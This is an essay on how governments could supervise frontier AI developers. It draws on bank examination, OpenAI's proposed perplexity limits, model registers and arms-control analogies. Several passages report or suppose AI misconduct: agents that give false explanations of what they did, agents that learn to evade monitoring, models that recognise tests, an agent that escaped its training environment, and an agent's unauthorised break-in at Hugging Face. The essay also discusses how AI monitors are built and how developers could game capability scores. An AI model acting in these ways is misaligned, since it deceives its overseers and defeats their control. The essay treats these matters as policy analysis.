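After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and staff who were reluctant to voice disagreement. These cultural problems could arise even among examiners who never wanted a job at a bank. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the OCC could also do more about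 the risk of capture.

Wills lists several remedies from existing practice. Agencies can move examiners to another company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and have outsiders review their work. They can also compare several companies on the same question, appoint someone to argue the opposite case, or divide supervision between agencies.

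Some of these would be harder to use in AI. Five years is a long time at a frontier developer, but an examiner who moved every year would lose much of the knowledge that makes supervision useful. A long waiting period might discourage the people a government needs to recruit, because few employers outside the leading companies need their skills. Comparing companies looks more promising. A team could ask every frontier developer when it lets an internal model act without human approval. An examiner who had started to see her company's practice as normal would then see that others were stricter.

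The supervisor could also publish some figures after a delay, such as the number and age of unresolved findings at each company. Banks have a strong case for secrecy because bad news can start a run. An AI company's customers are less likely to leave all at once, so it has a weaker case for secrecy, except where a finding would reveal a security flaw.

### Numbers, pay and closure

Bank supervisors can also rely on measurements that have no good equivalent in AI. A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. A bank with $20 billion of capital and $200 billion of risk-adjusted assets has a capital ratio of 10 percent. If it loses $8 billion and its risk-adjusted assets stay the same, the ratio falls to 6 percent. The law restricts banks whose ratios fall below set levels, and regulators generally have to take over a bank within 90 days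 once its capital becomes critically low.

The capital ratio can mislead. Silicon Valley Bank reported a main capital ratio of about 12 percent at the end of 2022. This left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds the bank intended to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its total equity of $16 billion. But examiners could see the bonds and calculate their market price. An AI examiner has no comparable figure for how much could go wrong before a model caused serious harm. Without agreed measures, legislators cannot write precise rules, which makes the examiner's discretion more valuable, but it is also harder for anyone else to tell whether she has used it well.

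She could still measure some things that matter, such as the share of agents' actions that the company monitors, the time it takes to stop an agent after an alarm, and the number of employees who can override a safeguard. These figures describe precautions, not danger, but a sudden change in one would give her a reason to investigate.

Staffing is another difference. American bank supervisors can pay more than most federal agencies, and the OCC, which is funded by fees from banks, had more than 3,000 employees in 2024. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began. Leading AI companies offer some researchers millions of dollars a year, which no public agency will match. But people with experience in computer security or bank examination can do some of the work, such as checking who has access to what and whether managers followed their own procedures.

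Even an established supervisor can lose staff and political support. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervision workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and paperwork. That may be sensible for banks, whose financial risks have prices, but in AI, processes are often what an examiner can judge best.

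A bank also needs a government charter to operate, so even a polite request from its examiner carries the threat of closure. When American regulators close a bank, often on a Friday, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes control and tries to sell the business over the weekend, and most customers can use their accounts again on Monday. An AI developer in the United States needs no charter, and nobody has a comparable plan for closing one. Officials would have to protect the weights from theft, retain enough engineers to run the safeguards, and decide whether hospitals and other customers could keep using the model. Without such a plan, a supervisor might hesitate to close a company that much of the economy relied on, even if she had the legal power to do so.

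### Supervising autonomous AI

Supervisors of ordinary businesses investigate a failure, look for similar ones elsewhere and tell companies how to prevent them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach will work poorly when companies use AI agents that choose their own way to reach a goal. An agent may not act the same way twice, so one breach reveals little about the next. Its explanation of what it did may be plausible but false. A bank manager can also give an examiner a false explanation of a bad loan, but the examiner can check it against the manager's emails and his colleagues' recollections.

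Reed and colleagues study mainly British and European rules for companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms. Microsoft, which sells AI to many such companies, funded the research. But the argument does not simply favour suppliers, because Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover AI developers as well as the companies that use AI, according to what each knows and controls.

Reed and colleagues expect Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly within financial regulation. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for stress tests designed for AI. One reason is that agents at different banks may rely on similar models and training data and so make the same mistake at the same time, which an examiner studying one bank at a time would miss.

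Companies can monitor unpredictable agents as they work and block forbidden actions, but Reed and colleagues point out that training may teach agents to get around the monitoring if it stands between them and their goal. Companies also have a reason to monitor as little as they can, because detailed records may later prove that they knew about a problem. A supervisor could reduce this incentive by requiring the records and treating missing ones as a violation.

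People could not read all those records. If a developer's agents took ten million actions a day and an examiner needed ten seconds for each, she could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and checking them all would take about 3,500 examiners. Software would have to read the records first and refer the cases that needed human judgement to examiners.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under government supervision, already uses algorithms to search reports of securities trades for signs of manipulation. This works partly because the reports have a standard form, with a price, a quantity and a time. An AI agent's actions are harder to classify. A command that copies a large file could be a routine backup or the theft of a model's weights. To distinguish them, monitoring software would need information about the agent's task and who had approved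 it.

The monitor would probably be an AI model too, and it might share the weaknesses of the agents it watched. The supervisor could reduce this risk by using a model from a different developer and testing it regularly. For example, her staff might hide 200 staged violations among a week's records. If the monitor found 180, it would have missed 10%, but that rate would apply only to the kinds of violations the staff had thought to stage.

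## Forms designed for AI, and the case for keeping old ones

American law restricts a bank when its capital ratio falls below a set level. AI supervisors have no comparable number, but in November 2026 OpenAI suggested one from AI research. OpenAI's leaders want developers to use that number to agree on limits to how capable their models may become.

### A limit on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal's two principles. The limits can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first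 limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

They argue that without common rules a cautious company falls behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

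Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic set both periods itself and can change them.

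The draft SAFE AI Act that Hashim and colleagues describe would give this kind of power to CAISI, which could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The November announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office described an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A limit on capability growth goes further because it would also restrict developers whose models nobody yet considers dangerous. CAISI would therefore need a measure of growth that it could defend in court.

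### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence one word at a time, estimates how likely each possible next word is, and gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity on those words is 4. This means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give each word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2.

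Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

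Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put it to use. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the scores OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Converted to perplexity, the released scores fall from about 2.7 to 2.1, and he expects the next big changes at about 2.0.

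As models improve, evaluators have to keep writing harder tasks for the tests that METR and others use, but they can measure perplexity on any new text. Perplexity is less informative about danger, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. An official who set a limit of 0.70 would be guessing what a model at 0.69 could do.

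The official would also have to guess how soon developers would reach the limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer whose best model scored 0.76 would need about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the earlier pace, but less than five months at the later one.

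### Objections to the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the scores, along with each model's result on a capability index:

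| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change their scores by adjusting how they train a model or set up the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some words that occur in the test text. A developer cheating more carefully might give those words a probability of one in a billion.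 If one word in a hundred of the test text were affected, a model that would otherwise score 0.70 would score about 0.90, close to GPT-4's score. Auditors would probably notice this trick if they could read the training code, but there may be subtler ones.

The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The o3 experiments somewhat support this worry, since the model became much more responsive to its grader's preferences as training went on.

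Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (likely range 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' private models behaved similarly, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they would, especially once a limit had made other methods the only way to improve.

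Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, point out that researchers could also keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. Capabilities could then jump if the limit rose or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit with an independent adjudicator, preferably combined with restrictions on new training methods, because it would provide more time and others could improve it later.

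Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. OpenAI also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants several measures too, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports on AI's share of its research, its oversight of AI agents and its division of computing power. Reporting the division of computing power is close to the check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment, so an examiner would need a legal right to the records to verify the figures.

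The history of AI rules shows the danger of relying on one measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments' rules largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs would produce better models, just when companies were turning to other methods. Legislators who concluded that pretraining no longer mattered would have been proved wrong about a year later, when the losses of OpenAI's models began to fall seven times faster. Perplexity therefore looks more useful for deciding when examiners should investigate than for deciding which models a company may build.

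### Missiles and models

Rivals have agreed on ceilings before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, but not of warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is that AI developers would do the same, moving their effort to whatever the limit didn't cover.

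Another agreement, from 1974, barred underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. For years their estimates were too high, partly because the waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site than from Nevada, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed on better ways to measure. AI developers have a similar problem. Each measures perplexity on its own code, so their scores can't be compared. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare one set of text for all of them to use.

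AI limits would also be harder to verify than arms control limits, because satellites could count missile silos without permission, while measuring a model's perplexity requires the developer's help. OpenAI's proposed limits would rise as safeguards improved, so they resemble the capability thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy more than a fixed ceiling on missiles. The measure was designed for AI, but the rest of the proposal combines a treaty limit with a safety threshold.

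### Arguments that the old categories mislead

Some scholars object to borrowing templates at all. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) call it a "basic categorical error" to treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They argue that product rules take effect at the point of sale, after engineers have made the important design choices. Platform rules let individuals complain about violations of their rights, but do little about effects on public debate as a whole. Safety rules for infrastructure assume that someone can specify the risks in advance. Governments end up with a patchwork of conflicting rules.

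Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare this with American law on Bitcoin, which treats digital assets as property for tax purposes, as commodities in some markets and as securities in certain cases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a tax office and a market regulator classify assets for different purposes, so their classifications can differ without conflicting. A car can likewise be property, a product and a vehicle without causing many problems.

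Their alternative is to treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They claim only that these systems have power of their own, not that the systems are conscious or should count as legal persons. They identify five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and propose dividing authority among many centres, with the four actors checking one another.

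This design is itself borrowed from the separation of powers and federalism. Constitutional checks work partly because voters can remove officials and courts can overrule or punish them. People can retrain a model or switch it off, but usually only through the company that runs it, so most of the practical duties would still fall on the company. The map may be most useful for finding power that other rules miss, such as a model's influence in a benefits office whose staff accept nearly everything it recommends.

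Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes a similar complaint but proposes a much more ordinary remedy. Governments cannot regulate models they know nothing about, so Hadfield would start with a national register. To deploy their most advanced models in a country, developers would have to disclose the computing power and data used in training, the number of parameters, the safety tests they had run and the risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any standard or pass any test. The disclosures would go only to the government, which would use them to work out what kind of regulation it needed.

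Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend the registration of similar models, and customers would have to stop using them. Software might need to check a model's status every time a customer's program used it. Hadfield leaves open how this would work and whether it should apply to models a business uses only internally.

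Registration is one of the oldest forms of oversight. Hadfield traces it to the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed in China. Britain registered cars decades before it tested drivers, and American law already requires registration for cars, pesticides and medical devices. The American government has no such register for AI models, though China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.

Hadfield has two further proposals. One would register and identify autonomous AI agents, which could help people harmed by an agent find out who was responsible for it. The other would create regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and sell methods of regulation. These markets resemble Ball's proposal for competing independent verification organisations, and would need similar protection against AI companies choosing the most lenient examiner.

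### The law of the horse

Lawyers had much the same argument about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts had decided many cases about horse sales, horse races and people kicked by horses, but Easterbrook thought students would understand them better by learning the general law of property, contracts and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). He also doubted that lawmakers could match rules well to a technology they barely understood, and preferred clear rules that let people make their own bargains.

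The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that studying the internet teaches something general about law. Social norms, prices and the design of a place control what people do there, as law does. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website had no easy way to tell. A ban on selling pornography to children therefore protected them less well online. Lawmakers who wanted the same protection there had to change the technology, for instance by requiring browsers to signal a user's age or websites to check it.

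The same is true of AI. A rule that makes companies test their products protects people less if the product can recognise the test. But Easterbrook's advice still holds for many uses of AI. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether or not he uses a model to screen them.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* applies Easterbrook's side of the argument to AI. He argues that people have marvelled at new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, then feared them and then passed laws against them. The Catholic Church praised printing as a "divine art" before coming to see it as a threat. Dickinson thinks that laws on torts, contracts, property and crime can handle most new harms, because judges adapt them case by case. Special laws tend to favour large companies, which can influence the drafting and afford to comply. After Mississippi required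 social networks to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Updating agency rules is also slow and difficult.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this view. American computer crime law generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, and prosecutors might find no such person if an agent acted by itself. General law still offers a remedy without a new statute, because Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence and a court could decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken.

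Liability works less well when a developer cannot pay. If a model caused $3 trillion of damage and its developer had assets of $500 billion, the victims could recover at most a sixth of their losses, and the developer would have little financial reason to guard against anything worse than its own bankruptcy. Courts also learn about dangers from lawsuits, which come after the harm, and victims may not know that a model was involved.

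The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different case for existing methods in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" but consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it, as owners of electrified factories did. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build powerful models. For example, a request for a model to write a persuasive email does not show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can look for suspicious links and senders.

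Events since then support part of this. Utah lets an AI prescribe a few acne treatments under close supervision, which is roughly the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect in medicine. Change has been much faster inside AI companies, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. A model can also do harm before any customer has adopted it, for example by attacking another company during a test. Hadfield doubts that normal legal methods will be enough if AI develops as its builders expect, partly because AI may disrupt the legal system. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast and how far AI will develop. A legislator who isn't sure can still adopt measures that help in either case, such as a register or better defences for hospitals' computers.

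### What a new agency costs

The practical argument for keeping old forms is that they come with staff, courts and public acceptance. An established agency already has inspectors, offices and a list of the firms it supervises. Judges have spent decades deciding what a "defective" product is, so companies and their lawyers can predict a good deal about the next case. Nobody knows how a court would interpret a limit on "capability growth", and the first company to face a penalty would probably challenge it in court.

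The most ambitious American plan would build a new institution almost from scratch. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and the department would have a seat in the Cabinet. The department's staff would have to define superintelligence before enforcing the ban.

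The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how long a new agency can take to establish itself. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened a year later. Companies challenged its structure in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected its director from dismissal, and the Court upheld the bureau's funding only in 2024. The bureau could begin work long before then partly because it took over powers and staff from seven existing agencies. A new AI regulator could similarly recruit bank examiners, computer security inspectors and people from CAISI.

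Delay matters more when the technology changes as fast as METR found it changing at Anthropic. But an old agency saves time only if it has the right powers. The FDA had staff, laboratories and public trust when it began the Pre-Cert pilot, and five years later it still needed a new law.

### When to replace a form

Supporters of new institutions can always point to an old one that failed, and opponents can reply that it needed a larger budget. Officials can't settle the dispute without knowing why the old institution failed.

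A shortage of standards or staff is weak evidence that an existing form of oversight should be replaced. The EU has been short of technical standards and of people to evaluate models, but a completely new regime would need both too. Lawmakers can also often correct slowness within an existing form, for example by giving bank examiners deadlines.

If a rule's definition is too narrow, lawmakers should amend it, provided they can widen it without losing what made the rule work. The EU AI Act, for example, may not cover a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act's duties depend on the model being placed on the market. Lawmakers could make those duties begin when the developer first uses the model internally, and keep the Commission's powers to demand documents and impose fines.

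The case for replacing an old form is strongest when the form depends on something that isn't true of AI, and neither more money nor redrafted rules can make it true. Laboratory testing, for instance, depends on the specimen behaving in the laboratory as it does elsewhere. If models still behaved differently in tests after examiners had full access to their weights and training records, regulators should stop treating a good result as permission to release. They would need a new method, but the agency, its power to block a release and the courts that hear appeals could all stay.

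New forms should have to pass a comparable test. OpenAI has published scores for 13 models, so officials could check whether any perplexity limit would have held back the models that later caused trouble without stopping many harmless ones. They could test a register against the same incidents. Registering models at first internal use, rather than at deployment, would include those still under test, whether a new department or an old ministry kept the records.
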